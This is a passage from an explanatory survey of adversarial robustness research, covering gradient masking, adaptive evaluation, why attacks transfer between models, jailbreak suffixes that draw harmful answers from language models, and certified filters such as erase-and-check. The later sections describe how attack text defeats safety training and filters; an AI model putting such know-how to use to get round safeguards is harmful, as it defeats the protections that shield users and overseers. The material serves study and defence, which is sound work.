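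As a one-dimensional example, suppose an attacker can move an input up to one unit left or right along a line. The loss rises steadily to the right, and the network misclassifies any input moved more than 0.8 units in that direction. The single-step attack follows the slope at the starting point, moves the input one unit to the right and succeeds. Now suppose training puts a tiny dent in the loss around the starting point, which reverses the slope there. The same attack moves the input one unit to the left and fails, although moving it more than 0.8 units to the right would still cause an error. An attacker whose surrogate has no dent moves the input one unit to the right and succeeds against both versions of the network.

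This is gradient masking, and several measurements on the Inception v3 network are consistent with it. On an ordinary version of the network, the single-step attack reached 19 percent of the loss that a stronger attack with many steps achieved. After adversarial training, it reached only 7 percent, and the cosine similarity between the directions chosen by the two attacks fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not become flat. It had become sharply curved close to the photographs, which made the gradient there a poor guide to the loss further away.

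If the problem is a dent around the starting point, an attacker with full access can escape it by taking a small random step before computing the gradient. In the one-dimensional example, a random step of half a unit to the right leaves the attacker on the true slope, with half a unit left to reach the error. If the random step goes left, the attacker can try again. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on the real networks, using half the permitted distance for the random step and the other half for the gradient step. Both now made more errors under the white-box attack than under the transferred one:

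| Network after adversarial training | White-box, single step | Transferred from Inception v4, single step | White-box, random step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% |

The new attack still computed only one gradient. Against Inception v3, it caused more errors than an attack with two gradient steps, which had an error rate of 58.3 percent, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient at the photograph.

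The ordinary Inception v3 network had an error rate of 80.0 percent under the attack with a random step and 43.8 percent under the attack transferred from Inception v4. Adversarial training lowered these rates by 15 and 7.5 points, far less than the 43 points measured in the original white-box test.

The same thing happened with handwritten digits. One network had an error rate of 3.7 percent under the white-box single-step attack and 29.3 percent when the attack came from a different network. A network that randomly ignored part of each input during training was the exception, and this seems to have varied the training attacks enough to prevent masking.

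Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes many of its adversarial examples from other networks with fixed parameters, so the network in training can't weaken them by changing its own gradient. This reduced the masking and improved results against transferred attacks, but multi-step white-box attacks still succeeded about as often as before. Single-step training can still produce white-box robustness, though. A later version of the paper notes that Wong and colleagues (2020) achieved it with a similar randomised attack after tuning the sizes of its two steps.

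### Nine defences at one conference

Masking can also be part of a defence's design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They found that seven relied on this built-in masking, which they called "obfuscated gradients". Their new attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, while staying within each paper's chosen perturbation set.

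Thermometer encoding, one of the six, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips an entry, so an attack has no useful slope to follow. The inventors designed a white-box attack for the encoding and combined the encoding with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value, they reported 80 percent accuracy under that attack. But in the same paper, adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered accuracy to 67 percent.

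Athalye and colleagues took this reversal as a sign of masking. They ran the encoding as designed when computing the network's output, but substituted a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 30 percent, so the transfer test had revealed the problem but greatly understated its size. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47 percent accuracy under the attacks in the review, so the encoding appears to have reduced robustness.

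Other defences hid the gradient with randomness. One resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice was unreliable for the next. Its inventors reported 32.8 percent accuracy under their strongest attack and called an attack over many more random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices and reduced accuracy to zero. A third group of defences ran such long computations that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large by the time it was traced back to the image.

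The attack only partially broke Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with a similar one from an image generator before classifying it. The attack succeeded on 45 percent of handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues argue that a perfect version of this defence would have no robustness, because the generator can produce adversarial examples. In practice, the defence finds the replacement image imprecisely, which hindered the attack.

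The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training. Madry and colleagues trained against an attack with many gradient steps, and the review found no reason to dispute their results. Na and colleagues had made weaker claims from the start, after testing their defence against a strong attack.

Nine papers from one conference show that a white-box test by a defence's own inventors is weak evidence, even when the inventors tried to adapt the attack. They cannot show how often white-box tests mislead in general. Checking such work is also slow. For the review, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them, according to a testing guide published the following year by Carlini and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the review.

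### What a defender may keep secret

The guide separates secrets that a defence may reasonably use from those it may not. Robustness to outsiders doesn't show that a defence is robust to insiders, because the outsiders may have lacked only information that they could get from a leak or repeated queries. Kerckhoffs' principle therefore rules out relying on a secret algorithm, even for a system that nobody outside the company can inspect.

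Carlini and colleagues accept a small secret in a classifier, as cryptography accepts secret keys, if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't extract it through queries. Random numbers drawn anew for each input meet both conditions, if testers know the distribution they come from. A single random vector that the system adds to all its scores fails the second condition, because an attacker who knows roughly what the scores should be can subtract them from the output to recover the vector. A secret algorithm fails the first, because replacing it means inventing and testing a new defence.

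A defence can accidentally mask a model's gradient, so that an attacker who relies on that gradient can't find the direction in which to change an input to cause an error. The gradient of a surrogate model may still reveal nearly the same direction.

### Making the attack fit the defence

Carlini and colleagues argue that the soundness of an evaluation depends on its adaptive attacks. Existing attacks with their usual settings are not enough, because researchers tuned those settings on earlier defences. Testing a defence against the attack used in its training is also risky, as results on the Inception v3 network showed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same weakness in evaluations of language-model defences. Adaptive attacks bypassed 12 recent defences, with success rates above 90 percent for most, although the original evaluations had reported rates near zero for the majority.

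An attack may also fail because the testers stopped it too soon. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of gradient steps to check that the success rate no longer rises, and they cite a case that needed a million steps. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Some results can occur only if the attack is faulty. If each pixel value can move by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so accuracy must fall to chance. An attack that leaves accuracy higher has missed adversarial examples that exist. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs: a single-step attack that beats one with many steps, a success rate that doesn't grow with the permitted distance, and random sampling that finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack found none. They caution that these signs may not reveal every case of masking.

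Testers should also combine their attacks image by image, because listing each attack's results separately can make a classifier look safer than it is. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images correctly, one attack breaks images 1 to 300 and another breaks images 201 to 500. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 70 percent, but an attacker can try both, so testers should report 50 percent.

The guide warns against treating its checklist as proof of robustness. A defence could pass every item and still be useless, and some of the strongest defences known at the time did not pass them all.

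### Transferred attacks as a check

A transferred attack does not use the target's gradient, so gradient masking in the target can't misdirect it. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to choose a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data. A good choice is often the same network with the defence removed, because white-box attacks work well on it. Adversarially trained networks and groups of surrogates are also useful. Testers should look for inputs that the surrogate mislabels with high confidence, because these are more likely to fool the target.

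Evaluators should compare the results of the white-box and transferred attacks for each image. If the transferred attack breaks images that the white-box attack could not, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples, and those images are the place to start improving it. The overall success rates can hide this problem. For example, a white-box attack might break 400 images and a transferred attack 300, as expected, even though the white-box attack failed on 100 of those 300.

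A failed transfer test is much less informative than a successful one, because an attack can fail to transfer even when the target has plenty of adversarial examples. The result also depends on the choice of attack. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, starting with a random step strengthened white-box attacks but weakened transferred ones. With the random step, the error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 network under attacks from Inception v4 fell from 36.3 to 31.4 percent.

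Tramèr and colleagues' own defence later became an example of how transfer tests can overstate robustness. Their best network, an Inception ResNet v2 trained with the ensemble method, was 73 percent accurate under the worst of 20 transferred attacks. It also came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the defences. In 2020, Wu and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 22 percent with new attacks that transfer better.

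Average and worst-case results also differed widely in the final round of that competition. The winning defence averaged 95.3 percent accuracy over all submitted attacks, on a deliberately easy set of photographs, but only 11.8 percent against some of them. A different entry, which randomly perturbed images before passing them to Tramèr and colleagues' network, had the best worst-case accuracy, at 53.6 percent.

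### A standard test and its exclusions

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and results from different teams are hard to compare. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) set up public leaderboards for models that are all tested in the same way. For CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 or, on a separate leaderboard, move the image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.5. For ImageNet, the limit is 4/255 per pixel value.

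The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image therefore counts towards the final accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Two of the attacks follow the gradients of different loss functions and adjust their own step sizes. Another looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches at random, guided by the model's scores. For almost every model, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported, sometimes much lower.

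RobustBench accepts only models on which such a test has a fair chance of working. It excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that use randomness when classifying, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input. These categories closely match the three sources of obfuscated gradients in the 2018 review. Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defences of these kinds often only make gradient attacks harder, and that no standard test handles them reliably. The exclusion of models that use randomness also rules out randomized smoothing, although its certificates hold regardless of the gradients. The leaderboards thus report accuracy under attack and leave out certified accuracy.

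Even among the accepted models, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. One paper reported 52.4 percent accuracy for its model, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5 percent. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, caused more than ten points of that drop after the gradient attacks had finished. It should add very little at that stage, so Croce and colleagues suspected masking. They ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4 percent. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points. None of AutoAttack's four attacks is transferred from a surrogate model, so this check could miss masking that a transferred attack would expose.

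The leaderboards therefore show the lowest accuracy known from any attack next to the AutoAttack figure. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a network with 73.71 percent accuracy in both columns. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds an extra operation to a trained network, seemed to raise this to 75.28 percent under AutoAttack. But gradient attacks that approximate the added operation, a technique Athalye and colleagues had used to break thermometer encoding, reduced the figure to 73.10 percent, slightly below the original network's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench shows MeanSparse raising a network's accuracy from 42.67 to 44.78 percent under AutoAttack. The same kind of adapted attack reduced it to 42.25 percent, again slightly below the original.

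## Why attacks transfer between models, and when they do not

An attack built on one network can fool another only if the two make related mistakes. Separately trained networks have different parameters and often different designs, so their shared mistakes must have some other cause. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten theories of transfer and notes that researchers tested most of them with simple attacks, large input changes or undefended targets, which makes those tests weak evidence about today's defended classifiers.

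### Shared directions of weakness

The oldest explanation starts from linear classifiers, which multiply each pixel value by a weight and add up the results to get a score. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the score falls by about 0.96, although no single value contributes much.

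Suppose the attacker knows only a surrogate, whose weights have the same sign as the target's for 60 percent of the values. If all weights are equally large, 60 percent of the changes lower the target's score and 40 percent raise it, so the score falls by about 0.19. That may be enough to change the classification of a picture near the decision boundary. If the signs agreed for only half the values, as they would by chance, the changes would cancel out.

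Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2015 that neural networks are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in this way. By the same reasoning, if a step is short and the gradients of surrogate and target have a cosine similarity of 0.2, a transferred step has a fifth of the effect of an equally long white-box step. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.014, so even 0.2 means that the networks have a good deal in common. The training data are the obvious candidate for the source of this similarity, which linearity does not explain.

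### Fragile features and crowded representations

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks learn some features that predict the label well but an attacker can alter imperceptibly. For example, a faint texture might be more common in pictures of cats than in pictures of dogs. Training for accuracy rewards a network for using the texture, and a second network trained on similar pictures will probably learn it too. An attacker who adds the texture to a picture of a dog may fool both networks.

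If this is right, attacks should transfer poorly between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, because adversarial training penalises reliance on fragile features. Djilani and colleagues found this in both directions on ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255 per value. Against an undefended ResNet-50, attacks built on ordinary surrogates had success rates averaging 35 percentage points higher than those built on adversarially trained surrogates. Against defended networks, adversarially trained surrogates gave success rates about 6 points higher than ordinary ones. One attack on a defended Swin-L network succeeded on 0.5 percent of photographs when built on an ordinary surrogate and on 8.2 percent when built on an adversarially trained one. These results fit the theory but don't rule out other explanations, because adversarial training also changes other properties of a network.

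*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) attributes fragility to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so a network that represents seven classes in two dimensions must let their directions overlap. Evidence for one class then also changes the scores of others, and an attacker can combine many small, seemingly irrelevant changes to favour a wrong class.

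One experiment used artificial inputs that each contained evidence for several classes, and the correct label was the class with the most evidence. Recomputing that label after each attack made it possible to count only real errors. When a network had as many internal dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

With fewer dimensions, attacks did succeed, and how often they transferred depended on the training data. When evidence for each class appeared independently, networks with different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. Coupling the classes in pairs raised this to 33 percent. When neighbouring classes in a fixed cycle tended to appear together, the networks arranged the classes almost identically, and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

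The evidence from real images is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues found that image classifiers with different starting points arranged the classes similarly in their last layer. This arrangement helped to predict how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 for networks squeezed to two dimensions but only 0.16 for networks with ten. The two-dimensional networks were 59 percent accurate on unaltered pictures, and the ten-dimensional networks were 89 percent accurate. Based on experiments with toy models and a ResNet-18, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues claim that it is a sufficient cause, not a necessary one.

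The two explanations are compatible, but they differ on what makes a feature fragile. If a feature's fragility depends on how a network stores it, the same texture could be robust in one network and fragile in another. Attacks that use that texture would then transfer poorly between the two networks, even though both had learned it.

### Smoothness and similarity of the surrogate

The curvature of the surrogate's loss also affects transfer. If the loss curves sharply around a photograph, the gradient there may reflect small bumps peculiar to that network, and an attack that follows them can fool the surrogate but no other model.

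Zhang, Hu and colleagues studied this effect together with gradient similarity in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023). They call a model smooth if its loss has little curvature around the images. Their lower bound on the probability of transfer, adapted from earlier work, rises as the surrogate becomes smoother and as its gradients become more similar to the target's.

Making a surrogate smoother can make its gradients less similar to the target's. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training with small input changes made a network a better surrogate, while training with large changes made it a worse one. As the changes grew, curvature fell quickly and then levelled off, but gradient similarity to the targets kept declining. Slight adversarial training therefore made the surrogate much smoother with little loss of similarity, while stronger training reduced similarity further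 and added little smoothness. This may also be why the highly robust surrogates of Djilani and colleagues did so badly against an ordinary target.

On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, attacks with changes of up to 8/255 fooled a VGG16 network 29 percent of the time when built on an ordinary surrogate and 52 percent of the time when built on an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 4/255, adversarial training of the surrogate raised the success rate against a ResNet-50 from 54 to 59 percent but lowered it against a DenseNet-121 from 71 to 65 percent.

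These findings limit the linear explanation. If networks were linear around each image, their loss would have almost no bumps to smooth out, and smoother surrogates would bring little benefit. A more accurate surrogate can also transfer worse. Zhang and colleagues tried four common ways of varying the training images or labels, and the ones that produced the most accurate surrogates gave the worst transfer. All four reduced gradient similarity.

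Zhang and colleagues present the trade-off as a conjecture, and the evidence for it is mainly correlational. They also cite a large earlier study in real-world settings, which concluded that a surrogate's properties interact so chaotically that attackers can find a good surrogate only by trial and error.

### One function, two representations

Networks can make the same mistakes without being alike inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show this with two networks that compute exactly the same function. The first has the form

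f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ turns the input x into a list of H numbers, its representation, and the weights w turn the representation into a score. The second network uses a transformed representation and compensates for it in the weights:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

For any invertible matrix Q, the second network's score is w̃ · φ̃(x) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x), which equals the first network's score for every input.

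Both networks give identical scores on every input, including an attacker's altered input x + δ, so a change to the input transfers perfectly whatever Q is.

Suppose instead that the attacker adds δ to the representation. The first network's score changes by w · δ. The second network's changes by w̃ · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). The two effects are the same for every δ only if

wᵀQ = wᵀ

For a particular δ they might also coincide by luck, but an arbitrary Q gives no reason to expect it.

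Suppose one network represents a picture as (3, 5) and has weights (1, 0), so its score is 3. A second network represents the same picture as (5, −3), which is the first representation rotated by 90 degrees, and has weights (0, −1), so its score is also 3. Adding (−4, 0) to the first representation gives (−1, 5) and a score of −1, which changes the label if the threshold is zero. Adding the same vector to the second representation gives (1, −3), and the score is still 3.

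Gupta and colleagues then let Q be a random rotation or reflection. For a given ℓ2 length, the most damaging change to the first network's representation points along w. The transfer ratio R is the effect of that change on the second network divided by its effect on the first, and it equals the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Because Qw points in a random direction, R behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector in H dimensions. It is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√H and a typical size of

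E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

In some language models, representations have 4,096 numbers, so the standard deviation of R is 1/64, or about 0.016, and its expected size is √(2/(π × 4,096)), or about 0.012. A change that lowers the first network's score by 10 would typically move the second's by about 0.12, and half the time that movement would be in the wrong direction for the attacker. The probability that R exceeds 0.1 in either direction is less than three in a billion.

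By the paper's formula, quadrupling the number of dimensions only halves the expected size of the effect. This is slower than the exponential decline the paper describes. The probability that R exceeds a fixed level, such as 0.1, does fall exponentially.

The argument shows that internal differences need not stop an attack on the input from transferring. It doesn't explain why real networks, which compute different functions, so often agree on altered inputs, because complete agreement is one of its premises. Stevinson and colleagues come closer to explaining this. In their simplified networks, rotating all the feature directions together leaves the best attack on the input unchanged, but changing the angles between them can alter it. They argue that attacks transfer because similar training data lead to similar angles.

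### Changes to inputs and changes to representations

Gupta and colleagues tested their prediction on ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random starting points and were about 95 percent accurate on CIFAR-10. They looked for a single change that would make a network assign all 20 pictures of one class to another chosen class. They applied the change either to the pictures or to the activations in one of the network's layers.

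Changes to the pictures worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used to build them. Changes to the internal layers rarely worked on networks other than those used to build them. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks' representations have diverged least there. Building the attack on as many as seven networks did not help. The permitted changes ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 per value, well above the usual CIFAR-10 limit of about 0.03, so the success rates for altered pictures may not hold at that limit.

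The language-model experiment used eight open models, grouped by the length of their representations. The attacks fed in vectors that need not correspond to any words, rather than text. Attacks that drew harmful answers from one model had almost no effect on the others in its group. The attacks also worked inconsistently on the model they were built for, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their conclusions.

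The same kind of attack did transfer among a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 12 further-trained versions of it. Many attacks worked as well on another of these models as on the one they were built for. For every pair, the average cosine similarity between their representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

A second measure, centred kernel alignment, exceeded 0.99 for the related models but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. Rotating a representation does not change this measure, so two models can score highly on it and still differ by the kind of matrix Q that defeats an attack on the representation.

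In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues and Rando and colleagues separately found that images built to make one model that accepts both images and text give harmful answers did not work on other such models. Gupta and colleagues built attack texts on two models and tested each text on 14 others. A single text could succeed anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. There was some evidence that attacks transferred better to models that shared a language model with those used to build them.

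They attribute the failure of image attacks to transfer to the component that converts image features into a form the language model can use. This component differs so much between models that changing an image is more like changing the representation than changing the input. The attacks did transfer when they altered the representations directly after this conversion.

An image is still an input, which poses a difficulty for this explanation. If two models computed the same function of images, an attack image would transfer perfectly however each model converted it. The failures therefore show that the models respond differently to unusual images, plausibly because of the conversion step. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers have made attack images that transfer, with different aims or kinds of alteration. Their distinction is best read as a tendency whose strength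 depends on how similarly the models respond to the input in question.

### Defended classifiers under both kinds of attack

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) compared white-box and transferred attacks on 16 classifiers, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 classifiers under the most damaging of four white-box attacks and under the most damaging of four transferred attacks. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

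| Classifier | Certificates | Unaltered images | White-box attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | no | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% |
| PGD-AT (adversarial training) | no | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.0% |
| TRADES (adversarial training) | no | 84.9% | 56.8% | 70.5% |
| DeepDefense (penalty during training) | no | 79.7% | 0.0% | 58.8% |
| Convex (certified training) | yes, trained for 2/255 | 66.3% | 32.9% | 55.3% |
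| JPEG compression | no | 80.9% | 3.1% | 58.9% |
| RSE (random noise and averaging) | no | 86.1% | 23.5% | 59.8% |
| ADP (group of varied networks) | no | 94.1% | 12.2% | 70.4% |

White-box attacks did more damage than transferred ones to every classifier in the table. Gradient masking can reverse this order, but Dong and colleagues had adapted their white-box attacks to defences that hide the gradient.

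The undefended network kept 70 percent accuracy under transferred attacks, about the same as the two adversarially trained networks, probably because of the choice of surrogate. Dong and colleagues used TRADES as the surrogate for every other network, and PGD-AT for TRADES itself, because attacks from the other networks rarely fooled either of them. Attacks built on a strongly robust surrogate tend to transfer badly to ordinary networks, so the test was much harder for the adversarially trained networks than for the rest.

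Convex is the only CIFAR-10 defence in the table with certificates. It was trained to resist changes of up to 2/255, a quarter of the size allowed in the attacks, so its accuracy in this test neither confirms nor contradicts its certificates. Among the ImageNet defences, Dong and colleagues list RandMix, which randomises the input, as certified. It classified 52.4 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 78.0 percent for an undefended network.

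Djilani and colleagues ran a newer comparison on nine defended ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, with changes of up to 4/255. One of the strongest transferred attacks succeeded nearly 90 percent of the time against an undefended ResNet-50 but only 3 percent of the time against an adversarially trained one. AutoAttack, the standard white-box test, succeeded 44 percent of the time against the same defended network. On Swin-L, a much larger defended network, the best transferred attack succeeded about 1 percent of the time and AutoAttack 26 percent. The transferred attacks in these comparisons came from ordinary surrogates. Using adversarially trained surrogates narrowed the gap between transferred and white-box attacks but did not close it.

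Classifiers that did better under AutoAttack generally also did better under transferred attacks, although the differences among the best ones were small. A clear exception was an ensemble of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one. It ranked second on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard, but several transferred attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its ordinary member made it vulnerable, since the attacks came from ordinary surrogates. A leaderboard based on white-box attacks can thus rank defences in the wrong order for an operator mainly worried about transfer.

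### Defending only against public surrogates

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues designed a defence for that operator in *PubDef* (2023). They assume the attacker has full access to every public model for the task but cannot train a new one. The attacker can submit altered images to the target but cannot send the long series of queries needed to map its decision boundary. Sitawarin and colleagues expect other protections, such as secret parameters and query monitoring, to handle other attackers.

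To train a PubDef network, the developer builds attacks on three or four public models and teaches the network to label the attacked inputs correctly. The public models differ in how they were trained. For example, one is an ordinary network and another is adversarially trained. As in ensemble adversarial training, the attacks come from fixed models, so the developer can prepare them in advance.

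The defence was tested against 264 transferred attacks, built by applying 11 methods to 24 public models. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, followed by accuracy under the most damaging of these attacks. The adversarially trained networks are the most robust on RobustBench among those with the same design as the PubDef networks.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
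| No defence | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

The undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to zero, whereas the network that Dong and colleagues tested kept 70 percent. The networks were different, but the contrast suggests that a transfer test can miss a lot when it relies on one surrogate.

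PubDef also held up well against attacks it had not been trained on. Including them in the evaluation lowered its worst result by only 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 on ImageNet. Sitawarin and colleagues take this as a sign that the 264 attacks are more alike than researchers had expected. The average cosine similarity between attacks built on different adversarially trained models of the same type was 0.23 or 0.24, far above chance, which supports the idea that models share directions of weakness. The similarity was lower for ordinary models.

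A white-box attack reduced PubDef's accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, query attacks using 1,000 queries per image reduced it to 8.8 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for the adversarially trained network. Adding random noise to the inputs raised PubDef's accuracy under query attacks to 79.8 percent, slightly above the 78.9 percent of the adversarially trained network with the same protection, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 96.1 to 88.9 percent.

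The main dispute is whether real attackers are as limited as the defence assumes. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that white-box access is rare in practice and that defending against it reduces accuracy too much. They concede that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate, perhaps by using the target to label the training images, and might get past the defence. The defence also depends on keeping the parameters secret. An operator could retrain the network after a leak, but attacks built on the leaked version might well transfer to its replacement.

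### Language models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that attack text built with full access to open language models also drew harmful answers from commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. This led many researchers to believe that such text works on language models in general.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that belief on 13 open models. They used the same groups of surrogate models that had worked in 2023 to build attack texts, then measured how much each text raised the share of harmful answers. The texts transferred to some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, but did not increase the share for Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B or one version of Starling 7B.

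Developers had trained the resistant models for safety on preferences between answers, whereas many of the vulnerable models had only learned to imitate example answers. Using resistant models as surrogates did not help either. Attack texts built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not transfer to the 13-billion version, or the other way round.

Some of these attacks had little success to transfer in the first place. Attack texts built directly on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 raised its share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Meade and colleagues tested only three attack texts per group of surrogates, and they do not claim that transferable ones don't exist. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo but saw little to GPT-4. They conclude that the method does not reliably produce transferable text.

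Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used a much larger sample of 10,000 attack texts for each of four open models. They built 100 texts for each of 100 harmful requests and tested them on other requests and other models. Some texts failed on the request they were built for but succeeded on others. Transfer between models was also uneven. Texts built on Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than texts built on Qwen did on Llama.

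Ball and colleagues then looked for properties associated with successful transfer. Earlier research had found that a model's internal representations differ in a consistent direction between harmful and harmless requests, and that moving them along this "refusal direction" makes the model more or less likely to refuse. Ball and colleagues found that attack texts transferred more often if they moved the target's representation strongly away from refusal. Requests that were initially less aligned with the refusal direction were easier to attack. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a weak predictor of whether a text would transfer, explaining at most about 5 percent of the variation.

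These correlations may help to explain Meade and colleagues' results. An attack text has to overcome the target's tendency to refuse, which depends on the target's safety training as well as its resemblance to the surrogate. Both studies mostly used open models from 2023 and 2024 with 13 billion parameters or fewer, so their success rates are a poor guide to current commercial systems. The rates also do not apply directly to guard models, which only label text and so have no refusal to overcome.

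## Certified filters for harmful prompts

A certificate for a safety filter would prove that the filter still flags a harmful request after an attacker alters it. As with images, the proof needs a perturbation set, and nobody has found a fully satisfactory one for text. Current methods can handle only sets of added or replaced tokens, which leave out most ways of rewording a request.

### Why text has no natural distance

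*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that the Gaussian noise behind many image certificates has no direct counterpart for prompts, because prompts consist of discrete tokens. Noise for text has to delete, insert or replace whole pieces of the prompt.

The number of edits between two prompts is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. A certificate for small edits can therefore force a filter to treat two very different requests alike, such as questions about 5 mg and 50 mg of a medicine, and it does not cover most paraphrases.

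Some certificates count edits anyway. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts substituted words. It illustrates the danger with a sentence that calls an airline's response to delays "thoughtful". Replacing that word with "polite" can change whether a language model classifies the sentence as positive.

Certificates of this kind typically come from hiding some of the words at random, classifying many such copies and taking a vote. Suppose a text has 20 words, each copy keeps four of them, and an attacker has substituted two. About 63 percent of copies keep neither substituted word, so the attacker can change at most 37 percent of the votes. With two labels, the winning label stays the same if it had more than 87 percent of the votes before the attack. With five substitutions, the attacker can change up to 72 percent of the votes, so even a unanimous vote cannot be certified. CluCERT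 replaces the hidden words with synonyms, so a substituted word may also influence copies in which it is hidden, which this count does not allow for.

### Erase-and-check

People who attack a chatbot do not need to hide their changes from a human reader. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, note that the added text may look like gibberish and may be longer than the request itself, so a certificate for small, inconspicuous changes would miss it. They chose a perturbation set that contains a harmful request P followed by any text α of up to d tokens:

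S(P) = {P + α : α has at most d tokens}

Erase-and-check wraps an ordinary safety filter. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then removes tokens from the end one at a time, running the filter again after each removal, until it has removed d tokens. If the filter flags the whole prompt or any shortened version, erase-and-check flags the prompt.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful request of 12 tokens, and an attacker adds six tokens that make the filter pass the 18-token version. With d = 10, erase-and-check runs the filter on versions of every length from 18 tokens down to eight. The 12-token version is the original request, which the filter flags, so the attack fails.

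In general, if α has at most d tokens, erasing it from the end of P + α leaves P, so P is among the versions that the procedure checks. A single flag is enough, so if the filter flags P, erase-and-check flags P + α. If the filter is random and flags P with probability p, erase-and-check flags P + α with probability at least p.

As with image certificates, it makes no difference whether the attacker built α on a surrogate or on the defended system. With d = 20, the procedure makes 21 checks, which cover all of the roughly 10⁹⁴ texts an attacker could add.

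The certified accuracy is also easy to measure, because it equals the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues used two filters. Llama 2, which they instructed to label each text as harmful or not, flagged 92 percent of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 harmful requests in its test set. Without erase-and-check, 12 added tokens were enough to reduce DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

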